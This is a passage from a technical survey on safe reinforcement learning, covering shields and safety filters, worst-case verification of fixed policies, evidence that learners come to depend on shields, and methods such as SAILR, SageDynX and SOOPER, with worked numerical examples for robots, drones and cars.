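Once the policy is fixed, the MDP has no choices left, and a program can compute the probability of a violation directly. Let v(s, k) be the highest probability of a violation within k steps from state s, given the intervals learned for the transition probabilities. It is always 1 in forbidden states, and elsewhere v(s, 0) = 0 and

v(s, k + 1) = max Σ P(s′) · v(s′, k),

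where the sum runs over next states s′ and the maximum over all probabilities P that the intervals allow for the policy's action in s.

To find the maximum, the program gives each next state its lowest possible probability, then assigns the rest to the most dangerous states first, up to each state's limit. Suppose an action has a 1% to 5% chance of causing a violation, a 10% to 30% chance of leading to a state with a 20% risk of violation, and a 60% to 90% chance of leading to safety. The lowest values add up to 71%. Of the remaining 29 points, four go to the violation, 20 to the risky state and five to safety. The worst-case risk is 5% + 30% × 20% = 11%.

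The calculation should cover the policy's whole service life. Suppose the delivery robot will take the ledge 500 times, and the learned chance of a slip is 0.005% per trip, with an interval from 0.002% to 0.02%. The point estimate gives a 2.5% chance of a fall over those 500 trips, but the upper end of the interval gives 9.5%. Under a 5% limit, the designers must either collect more data or end the robot's service after about 250 ledge trips.

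Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, list two programs that verify learned policies in this general way, COOL-MC and MoGym. Their own software builds shields and can treat other actors in the environment as opponents who always make the most harmful move, so the resulting guarantee doesn't depend on guessing how they behave. However, it lists every state individually, so it works only for small state spaces.

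A good reward record can't replace the safety calculation. In one test, a learner had to cross slippery tiles next to lava. Without a shield, it reached a reasonable reward but kept slipping into the lava throughout training.

The result is only as reliable as the intervals. The designers must also write a function that maps the system's observations to states of the model. If this function is wrong, the policy they verified differs from the one that will run.

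### Running without protection in a simulator

A simulator can run the actual software, including the translation function, and nothing breaks when the policy fails. In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023) tested each shield with a million simulated runs. If a million runs produce no violation, the chance of a violation is at most about 0.0005% per run, with 99% confidence. They let a random agent act under the shield because a trained one might rarely try anything dangerous. To test a final policy, designers should instead run the policy itself and vary the starting states and disturbances.

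A policy with no failures in one simulated setting may still fail in another. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) trained policies with three moving agents and four obstacles, then removed the safety filter (another name for a shield). Policies trained with the paper's full method had no collisions in that setting, but with 16 agents they collided in 2% to 13% of episodes. Any bound on how often a rare danger occurs holds only for the simulator.

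### When protection or learning should resume

The designers should write down before the handover which events will bring back the shield or the baseline policy. Reasonable choices are:

- the system enters a state that the handover check didn't cover;
- the system makes a transition that the graph rules out;
- warning events become more frequent than the model allows;
- the service life used in the worst-case calculation ends.

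The designers need to count warning events. Suppose that, according to the model, the robot wobbles on at most 0.1% of crossings. If the model is right, the probability of five or more wobbles in 1,000 crossings is at most 0.4%, so five wobbles are a good reason to switch back. If the designers check after every crossing instead of once per thousand, they need confidence sequences, for the same reason that a learner that decides when to stop needs them.

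After the switch, a new learning period can begin, with its own risk budget. This requires keeping the shield in working order, which offsets part of the savings from removing it. Monitoring doesn't help against dangers that give no warning in time, such as a slip on the ledge, so only the checks made before the switch protect against those.

### Evidence that learners depend on the shield

Policies trained behind a shield often do badly without it. The case study in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* used a two-player version of the computer game Snake, in which a snake wins by eating all its apples first or by cutting off the other snake. The researchers trained four deep Q-learning agents with a reward that encouraged risk-taking. One had no shield, and another had a shield that blocked dangerous moves without changing the reward. The other two had "informed" shields, which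 also gave the agent a reward of −100 for every blocked move. The strict informed shield blocked any move with even a slight risk, while the lenient one blocked only very dangerous moves.

After 270,000 training steps (at one point, the paper calls them episodes), each policy played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with one.

| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
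| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield that only blocks | 698 | 906 |
| Strict informed shield | 776 | 919 |
| Lenient informed shield | 741 | 925 |

All four agents did about equally well when tested with a shield. When tested without one, the agent trained without a shield did best, even though it earned less reward during training than the others. Blocked moves never cause a crash during shielded training, so the agent can rate them as highly as safe ones.

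The informed shields were meant to fix this but closed only part of the gap. The researchers suggest that the danger is harder to learn because the penalty falls on a move that might lead to a crash later, rather than on the move that causes it. For a second, more cautious type of agent, the strict informed shield greatly reduced crashes after the shield was removed, but the agent trained without a shield still had fewer.

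*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* reports the other early test, which compared sudden with gradual removal of the shield. The learners trained for 5,000 episodes on six simulated grid tasks. In two settings, the shield was fully active for the first 1,000 episodes. The researchers then switched it off in one setting and, in the other, applied it with a probability that fell from 1 to 0. The table gives the average number of episodes with a violation.

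| Shield | During learning | After learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Always on | 0 | 0 |
| Switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Faded out | 27 | 5 |

After the sudden removal, nearly half of the remaining 4,000 training episodes had a violation. Fading avoided nearly all of these violations, because the learner adjusted while the shield was still partly active.

In the grid tasks, even removing the shield suddenly left a safer policy than training without one, the opposite of the Snake result. One likely reason is that these learners kept training after the shield was removed, while the Snake policies were fixed. The grid tasks were also so hard that unshielded learners often failed to learn them. The Snake test is closer to a bounded learning period because in both, learning stops when protection ends.

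Both studies date from 2022, but the problem persists. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, agents trained with soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used learning algorithm, collided in 98.3% of episodes after the researchers removed the filter. The paper attributes this to action aliasing, which means the learner can't tell apart proposals that the filter turns into the same action, as with the delivery robot's "ledge" and "road". Agents trained with a second algorithm, which keeps closer to the actions in its data, collided in 8.0% of episodes.

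### Training a policy to do without the shield

*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) introduces SAILR, a method that penalizes the learner for every intervention so that it stops proposing actions that need one. The designers must know which states are unsafe and supply a backup policy that is probably safe from the starting state. They also need an estimate of how risky each action is if the backup policy takes over afterwards.

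During training, the backup policy intervenes when the proposed action is riskier than the backup action by more than a threshold η. If η is 2%, it intervenes when the proposed action has a 4% risk and the backup action has a 1% risk. On the robot's slope, every action leads to a fall, so the difference is zero and the backup policy does not intervene.

The learner trains on a surrogate MDP, a modified version of the problem in which a blocked action gives a reward of −1 and ends the run. In the real environment, the backup policy then leads the system to safety, but the learner doesn't train on those steps. The surrogate MDP has no separate safety constraint, so any ordinary learning algorithm can solve it.

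With rewards scaled to between 0 and 1, the delivery robot earns 1/3 per road trip, so staying on the road forever is worth 3.3 at a discount factor of 0.9. If the rule blocks the ledge, proposing it is worth −1 in total, because the robot receives a penalty of −1 and no later rewards. The informed Snake shields also penalised blocked moves, but the game continued afterwards.

Wagener and colleagues prove two guarantees for the policy when it runs without interventions. Let ε be the gap between its value and the best possible value in the surrogate problem. The risk of a violation, with later violations discounted like rewards, is at most

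(estimated risk of the backup policy) + (σ + η) / (1 − γ) + ε,

where σ measures how far the risk estimates may fall short of being cautious. The loss in reward compared with the safe-optimal policy is at most

2P / (1 − γ) + ε,

where P is the discounted probability that the safe-optimal policy would trigger an intervention. The rule limits where the learner can explore, and this is the price.

Suppose γ is 0.99, the backup policy has a risk of 1%, σ is 0, η is 0.0001 and ε is 0.01. The final policy's risk is then at most 3%. If P is 1%, the final policy loses at most about 2 out of a possible total reward of 100. But an ε of 0.01 means coming within 0.01% of that total, and designers can rarely confirm that a neural network comes that close.

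Discounting also gives late violations little weight. At γ = 0.99, a policy that is certain to fall at step 1,000 has a discounted risk of 0.004%. Designers who use SAILR therefore still need the worst-case calculation over the full service life.

Wagener and colleagues report that in simulated robotics tasks, their method led to far fewer violations during training than standard safe-learning methods, and the final policies performed well and ran safely without intervention.

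*Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* instead trains the policy to imitate the filtered actions while it also learns from reward. This imitation reduced collisions in the training setting from 98.3% to zero. Giving reward more weight raised the share of agents that reached their goals from 93.2% to 97.9%, but also led to more collisions in the 16-agent test.

### Adding a shield only after training

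Designers can also do the reverse, training without a shield in a simulator and adding one for deployment. In 2023, Brorholt and colleagues compared the two orders on five simulated systems, including a car that must follow another closely, a voltage converter and an oil pump. They repeated each training 10 times and evaluated each trained policy on 1,000 runs. Shields used from the start of training gave better results than shields added afterwards. A policy trained without a shield may rely on actions that the shield later blocks, and each correction then disrupts its strategy.

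For the car, adding the shield only after training gave an average cost of 11,371, and the shield corrected the policy 13.5 times on average. This shield picked at random among the safe replacement actions. Choosing the one with the lowest expected cost reduced the average cost to 10,768 but raised the number of corrections to 17.4. With the shield in place during training, the cost was 6,912. Most of the extra cost therefore came from what the policy had learned without the shield, and choosing better corrections couldn't remove it.

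Adding a shield after training can still prevent many violations when retraining is impractical, as with large robot policies that take camera images and written instructions. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026) added a filter to several such policies and raised the share of safe runs in all eight comparisons, by 11.5 to 30.8 percentage points. The filter used an exact simulator to look ahead, which a physical robot doesn't have. In *CarryOn* (2026), a shield reduced the share of simulated runs with a violation from 71.1% to 22.7%. A version of the same policy trained on 19,664 safe demonstrations, without a shield, had violations in 52.6% of runs.

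Late shields are also easy to reuse. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) applied one filter to two policies trained on demonstrations. The filter cut the weaker policy's violations by 63.6% and rarely interfered with the stronger one.

### Keeping or removing the shield

A final policy can run without the shield if its model is small enough for an exact check, its worst-case risk over its service life is within the limit, and the environment is unlikely to change. It should also have passed its simulated runs unshielded. In the finite cases where the extracted policy behaves exactly like the shielded learner, removing the shield does not reduce reward.

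The shield should stay if the policy is a neural network that nobody can check in every state, if it trained behind a shield without learning to avoid interventions, or if people and objects move unpredictably. Jin and colleagues note that in changing environments, checking each action as it comes up can give strict guarantees, while checking a policy for all states in advance often gives only probabilistic ones.

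A policy can depend on the shield without harm as long as the shield stays. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that if a filter prevents all violations and blocks nothing else, a learner trained and deployed with it eventually performs as well as the best safe policy. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses the same filter in both training and deployment so that the policy learns to avoid unnecessary corrections.

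| Choice | Computation | Lost reward | If the environment changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the policy and remove the shield | Heavy before release, light afterwards | None in the finite cases above | The checks no longer apply |
| Train with a shield and keep it | At every step | None in the long run if the shield is ideal | The shield needs a new model |
| Add a shield after training | At every step | Can be large: 65% higher cost for the car | The shield needs a new model |
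| Train with SAILR and remove the interventions | Light after training | Grows with how often the best policy would trigger an intervention | The guarantee no longer applies |

The shield's computation at each step can be small or prohibitive. In *CarryOn*, the shield's geometric calculation took 21 milliseconds and the policy took 48, although perception took another 171. The Snake shield took less than a second to look up to 17 steps ahead, but about three seconds in the worst case for 20 steps, and the time grows exponentially with the number of steps.

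The strongest argument for keeping the shield is that the environment may change after training. Jin and colleagues trained an agent on a small grid and then placed obstacles across its usual route. Without a shield, the agent ran into them. A basic shield that replaced unsafe moves with "stop" prevented the collision but left the agent stuck. A shield that also looked ahead and re-estimated the value of nearby moves found a new route, taking 1.15 seconds per step. Both shields had information about the new obstacles, and a shield with the old map would have let the agent hit them. In a physical test in *CarryOn*, researchers trained a robot arm without obstacles and then added one. The arm completed none of its 20 attempts without contact when unshielded, and all 20 with the shield.

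If the decision to remove the shield is close, the designers can stop training, leave the shield on and count how often it corrects the final policy in the real environment. Each correction reveals an unsafe choice before it does any damage. After 3,000 independent runs without a correction, they can be 95% confident that the shield would correct the policy in at most 0.1% of runs. The test detects only dangers that the shield's model includes.

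## Applying the procedure to systems with continuous motion

Most of the methods so far need a list of states. The elimination loop goes through the list state by state, and a learned model counts how often each action leads from one state to another. A drone flying in a vertical plane has a state of six numbers: two for position, two for velocity, one for tilt and one for the rate of tilt. If the designers round each number to one of 100 values, the list has 10¹² states. Rounding can also combine safe and unsafe positions into one state. If positions near a wall are rounded to the nearest 10 cm, a drone at one edge of that range may clear the wall while a drone at the other edge hits it. Without rounding, the drone almost never returns to the same state, so the model has no repeat visits to count.

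### Replacing the list

The main example here is SageDynX, the algorithm from *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*. It controls a system of the form

x(k + 1) = f(x(k), u(k)) + η(k),

where x is the state, u the action and η random noise that never exceeds a known bound. The designers know which states and actions are forbidden, but they don't know f, the dynamics.

A smoothness assumption takes over the role of the list. If f can't change abruptly, a measurement at 2.0 metres per second also says something about 2.1. SageDynX makes such inferences with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts an unknown function from measurements and attaches an uncertainty σ to each prediction. The uncertainty is small near the data and grows with distance from it. The designers must supply a number B that limits how strongly f can vary. With probability at least 1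 − δ, the true dynamics then stay within √β · σ of the prediction for every state and action, after every update, where

√β = B + √(G + 2 ln(n/δ)).

G measures the information in the data collected so far, and n is the number of state variables. The set of plausible models contains every function within these limits, and new data can only remove models from it.

The safe region is also hard to compute in continuous space, so the designers start from a small part of it, called a terminal safe set. For a drone, this could be the states in which it hovers or nearly hovers. The set must have three properties:

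- A known policy keeps the system inside the set for ever, under every plausible model and all permitted noise.
- The system can get from any point in the set to any other within a fixed number of steps, without leaving it.
- The set never shrinks when the model is updated.

One way to construct such a set is to find a quantity, similar to energy, that decreases under every sampled model until the system comes to rest. A state outside the set is safe enough to visit if the learner has a plan that is certain to return the system to the set.

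### Planning, measuring and stopping

The basic version of the algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Starting in the safe set, search for a policy for the next H steps that avoids violations under every plausible model and ends in the safe set. Under at least one plausible model, it must also pass through a point where the uncertainty is at least ε_d.
2. If no such policy exists, stop.
3. Run the policy and record every state and action.
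4. Update the Gaussian process, discard the models that no longer fit, and return to step 1.

The drone may not reach the uncertain point, because the dynamics that would take it there are unknown. But the learner learns something either way. If the drone follows the predicted path, it takes a measurement at the uncertain point. If it ends up somewhere else, the prediction must have been wrong along the way, and the recorded path includes a measurement from a place where the model was uncertain.

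This loop also keeps the system from ending a bounded learning period outside the safe set, because every plan ends inside it. If N is fixed, designers only need to prevent new plans from starting when fewer than H steps remain.

### Three tolerances

The algorithm uses three tolerances. A measurement counts as informative if the uncertainty at that point was at least ε_c. The planner looks for points with a larger uncertainty, ε_d, to allow for the difference between the planned and the actual path. The guarantee covers only manoeuvres that keep a margin of at least ε from every limit.

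Let L be the largest factor by which the distance between two nearby trajectories can grow in one step, and L_w the fastest rate at which uncertainty can change with the state. With S = 1 + r + r² + … + r^(H−1) and r = L + L_w, the planner's tolerance is

ε_d = ε_c + L_w · S · (ε_c + noise bound).

If there is no noise and the policy's actions change no faster than the state, ε must then exceed 4 · S · ε_d. The table shows the result for ε_c = 1 cm and L_w = 0.1.

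| Steps per plan, H | L | ε_d | Smallest guaranteed margin ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 2.6 cm | 1.65 m |
| 31 | 1 | 19 cm | 140 m |
| 31 | 0.8 | 2.0 cm | 75 cm |

The margin reaches 140 metres, which is useless for a drone, even though the model is accurate to within centimetres. The formula covers the worst case, in which errors grow as fast as possible at every step, so the margin grows exponentially with the length of the plan when r is above 1. If the controller makes neighbouring trajectories converge, as in the last row, the margin stays below 80 cm however long the plan is.

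Reducing the margin in the first row to 10 cm requires an ε_c of about 0.6 mm. The limit on the number of updates grows at least as fast as 1/ε_c², so this would take about 270 times as many updates. Noise also sets a minimum margin that more data can't lower. If noise can move the system by 1 mm per step, the margin in the first row can't go below about 12.5 cm.

### What the theorems guarantee

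Theorem 1 covers the basic loop. It assumes a correct B, known limits on how fast the dynamics, uncertainty and policies can change, and a safe set with the properties above. It also assumes that each new measurement adds less and less information, which holds for the usual smooth functions on a bounded space. With probability at least 1 − δ, there is then no violation at any step, and learning stops after at most n* updates, or n* · H steps. Here n* is the largest number that satisfies

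n* / (β · γ) ≤ C / ε_c²,

where γ is the most information that n* updates could provide and C depends on the plan length and the noise.

When the loop stops, the learner can certify every manoeuvre that keeps the margin ε and is connected to those it already knew to be safe. Two manoeuvres are connected if a series of small changes leads from one to the other without passing through an unsafe one. For example, a car might be able to stop in front of a ditch at low speed and jump over it at high speed, but land in the ditch at every speed in between. Neither this learner nor any other algorithm that runs only safe policies could discover the jump.

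Learning the dynamics everywhere is unnecessary if the task needs only a few manoeuvres, so SageDynX itself adds a test based on reward. It computes the highest reward any plausible model allows and the highest reward it can guarantee under all of them. When the two are close enough, it stops exploring, much as a learner in a finite MDP stops when the upper and lower bounds on a policy's value meet. Until then, it explores near the most promising path. It replans as soon as it has an informative measurement, without first returning to the safe set, though it always has a plan for returning.

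Theorem 2 also assumes that the dynamics inside the safe set are already known to within ε_c. The returned policy's expected reward is then within K · ε of the reward of the best connected manoeuvre that starts anywhere in the safe set and keeps the margin, where K is a constant. This comparison covers only one planning horizon, which for the simulated car described below is 31 steps, or less than two seconds. The final policy is therefore a short manoeuvre that begins and ends in the safe set, and the theorem doesn't show that repeating it comes close to the best possible reward over an hour.

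The paper also proves that any algorithm with such a guarantee needs a minimum number of samples. For one common type of very smooth function, SageDynX matches this minimum "up to logarithmic factors". The minimum includes log(1/ε) raised to the power n/2, while the algorithm's bound has it raised to the power 2n. For a drone with six state variables (n = 6) and ε = 0.01, the algorithm's logarithmic factor is about 930,000 times as large, ignoring constants.

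### A simulated drone, car and pendulum

The drone had to follow a heart-shaped path in a constant wind, and the car had to follow a reference path around a track. The researchers compared SageDynX with a controller that never updated its model and with a two-stage learner that explored for 500 steps with the drone, or 1,000 with the car, and then pursued reward. They measured cumulative regret, which here meant the total distance from where a controller with perfect knowledge of the dynamics would have been.

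Averaged over 10 runs, SageDynX had about a tenth of the regret of either alternative on both tasks. It strayed from the best path at first to collect data and then stayed close to it. There were no violations with the drone or the car. Computing the car's next actions took 32 milliseconds on a laptop processor, within the 60-millisecond time step. In a third test, with a pendulum, SageDynX also followed the best path much more closely than the controller that didn't learn.

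For the drone, the learner had to estimate only the weights of 21 given functions, which is far easier than learning an arbitrary smooth function. It also began with measurements at 256 points, on a grid across the whole permitted range with two values for each of the six state variables and two actions. A physical drone would have had to fly at the edges of that range to collect them.

### Switching to a baseline policy

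*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) uses a baseline policy instead of SageDynX's terminal safe set. Its algorithm, SOOPER, learns in episodes and must keep the expected total discounted cost of each episode at or below a limit d. The baseline policy, called a prior, can come from a simulator or from old data.

Before each action, SOOPER computes

Φ = (cost so far) + γᵗ · Q(s, a),

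where γ is the discount factor, t the current step and Q a cautious estimate of the cost of taking action a in state s and following the baseline from then on. The estimate includes a penalty for every uncertain state along the way. If Φ is below d, the learner takes its action. Otherwise the baseline takes over.

Suppose d is 10, the cost so far is 6 and γᵗ is 0.5. An action with a predicted cost of 4 and an uncertainty penalty of 3 gives Φ = 6 + 0.5 × 7 = 9.5, so the learner may take it. An action with a predicted cost of 5 and a penalty of 4 gives 10.5, which triggers the switch. If more data reduce that penalty to 2, Φ falls to 9.5 and the learner may take the action.

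The learner trains mostly on simulated episodes from its own model. Each simulated episode ends where the switch would occur, and the learner receives as its final reward a cautious estimate of what the baseline would earn from there. It therefore learns to avoid the switch only where it can do better than the baseline. Wendl and colleagues contrast this with earlier methods such as SAILR, which leave designers to tune the final reward. SOOPER also adds a bonus for visiting uncertain states, so the learner doesn't need a separate exploration phase.

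Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every episode's policy respects the cost limit. The baseline must be safe under every model plausible at the start. Its expected cost from every state, including states only the learner would visit, must also be no higher than the best safe policy's. The guarantee limits only the average cost, whereas SageDynX rules out violations at every step.

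Their second theorem limits the total reward lost over N episodes to the order of Γ^(7/2) · √N, where Γ is the most information that the data could provide. This guarantees that the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero only if Γ grows more slowly than about the seventh root of N. Both theorems apply to the learner's policy and the switch together, so nothing guarantees that the policy is safe once the designers remove the switch. SOOPER is therefore closer to a permanent shield than to a bounded learning period.

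The penalty in the proof is also large. Suppose the cost is at most 1 per step, the discount factor is 0.99, there are four state variables, the confidence factor is 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 cm. One millimetre of uncertainty in a single step then adds about 30 to the predicted cost, when the highest possible cost of an episode is 100. A learner that followed the formula exactly might hand over to the baseline almost immediately.

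### Results on benchmarks and a real race car

In five simulated tasks, the researchers trained baselines under slightly wrong dynamics and continued learning under the true ones. SOOPER stayed within the cost limit throughout learning on all five, and its final reward was at least as high as that of any competing method that also did so, including SAILR. It also worked on a pole-balancing task with 64 × 64-pixel camera images, and with a baseline trained only on two million recorded transitions.

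The hardware test used a remote-controlled race car that received 60 commands per second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The baseline came from a simulator and took a cautious route. Over five repetitions, SOOPER roughly doubled the baseline's reward and kept the average measured cost within the limit. This is stronger evidence than a simulation would give, because the real car's motors and position measurements had delays that the theory doesn't model. But an average cost within the limit doesn't mean the car never touched a tyre.

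### Starting from a single safe control

*Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli, 2025) requires less prior knowledge. A control in this paper is a complete course of action described by a few numbers, such as the two directions in which a vehicle accelerates. The learner needs only one control known to be safe and one, possibly the same, known to end where the system can be reset. It doesn't need a model or a baseline that works everywhere.

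The learner estimates how likely each control is to keep the system safe and to end in the reset region. In each round, it picks the most uncertain control among those whose cautious estimates meet both requirements, runs it many times and updates its estimates. It stops when every permitted control's uncertainty is below a threshold η. The controls that remain permitted form a certified set that can be used later without a shield.

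The certificate is weaker than it sounds, though, because Brogat-Motte and colleagues only require the system to be inside the safe region with probability at least 1 − ε at each moment. If every run spends a tenth of its duration outside the region, and these periods are spread evenly across runs, then 90% of the runs are inside at any moment. The control meets the requirement with ε = 0.1 even though every run leaves the safe region at some point.

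Learning can also take a very large number of runs. If the system is smooth enough, the number of rounds grows no faster than 1/η³, and each round needs at most the cube of that number of runs. Halving η therefore multiplies the bound on rounds by 8, the bound on runs per round by 512 and the bound on total runs by 4,096.

In a simulation, a vehicle explored a square area with strong random disturbances in one part. The researchers tried several values of ε, using the same value for the reset requirement each time, and let the learner explore for 1,000 rounds. They then compared its safety predictions with the true probabilities for controls across the whole range.

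| Permitted chance of being outside the safe region | Mean squared error of the safety predictions |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.70 |
| 30% | 0.52 |
| 50% | 0.37 |
| No limit | 0.002 |

An error of 0.70 is very large for a probability. But the method predicts safety probabilities near zero for controls far from its data, so most of the error probably comes from safe controls that it never tried and treats as unsafe. These errors shrink the certified set but don't add unsafe controls to it. Strict limits can stop exploration altogether when every path to new controls passes through some that are barely safe, and the theorem doesn't guarantee how large the final set will be.

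### When the smoothness or noise assumption is wrong

Suppose a drone measures a sideways push of 0.2 m/s² from the wind and can counteract up to 1 m/s². The designers assume that the push changes by at most 0.1 m/s² per metre. Under this assumption, the push five metres away is at most 0.7 m/s², so the procedure allows the drone to fly there. If the push actually changes by 0.5 m/s² per metre near the corner of a building, it could reach 2.7 m/s² and drive the drone into the wall. The plan was safe under every plausible model, but the true dynamics were not among them. The 1 − δ probability of safety does not apply, because it depends on the assumption being true.

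Overestimating the rate of change is safe but slows exploration. If the assumed rate is 0.3 per metre, the drone may fly only 2.7 metres from its last measurement instead of 8. Brogat-Motte and colleagues recommend overestimating when the true limit is unknown. In SageDynX, if B is 2 and the square-root term in √β is 3, doubling B raises √β from 5 to 7 and roughly doubles the number of updates the theorem allows for. No overestimate helps if the dynamics jump, as when a wheel hits ice or a pedestrian steps into the road.

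Wrong noise bounds cause a similar problem. If the noise follows a normal distribution and the designers set the bound at three standard deviations, it covers 99.7% of steps for one state variable. Over 500 steps, the chance that the noise exceeds the bound at least once is 74%. Exceeding it once may not cause a violation, but it voids the guarantee for the current plan. A bound at five standard deviations reduces the chance to about 0.03% but requires larger margins. The noise must also average to zero. A steady wind becomes part of the learned dynamics, but a wind that changes direction after an hour makes the earlier data misleading, because all three methods assume that the dynamics stay the same.

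Designers can detect some of these errors by comparing each new state with the prediction. If the difference exceeds √β · σ plus the noise bound, an assumption has probably failed. The warning comes only after the step, however, and the plan for returning to the safe set depends on the same assumptions. The published experiments with SageDynX didn't test a wrong smoothness or noise bound, so they don't show how much error it tolerates.

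### How the programs differ from the proofs

| Method | In the proof | In the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| SageDynX | Every plan is safe under all plausible models | Plans are safe under 15 sampled models for the drone and car, and 50 for the pendulum |
| SOOPER | The uncertainty estimates are correct, and the reward and cost functions are known | Several neural networks estimate the uncertainty from their disagreement, and the program also learns reward and cost |
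| Brogat-Motte and colleagues | The learner searches all permitted controls, with confidence margins based on known limits | The learner searches nearby controls, with margins that the researchers tune |

For SageDynX, the sampling matters most. A fixed plan that is safe under 15 randomly drawn models could still be unsafe under up to 18% of the plausible models, at 95% confidence, or about 6% if 50 models are drawn. These figures are optimistic because the program chooses each plan to suit the models it has drawn. The theory allows sampling if the planner also keeps an extra distance from the limits, but the experiments left out this margin. The researchers instead adjusted the number of samples until the constraints held, which is easy in a simulator but could crash a physical drone.

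The program also plans a fixed sequence of actions, although the theory allows policies that react to the state. A fixed sequence can't correct for disturbances, so the range of possible paths is wider and the program is more cautious.

SOOPER's neural networks provide an empirical estimate instead of a guarantee. Networks trained on the same data can make similar predictions that are all wrong, in which case Φ is too low and the switch to the baseline comes too late. Wendl and colleagues report that the estimates were reliable in their tests. The proof also assumes that the baseline stays in control after the switch, but the published rule repeats the test at every step, so control could switch back. To match the proof's assumption, the switch would need to stay on until the episode ends.
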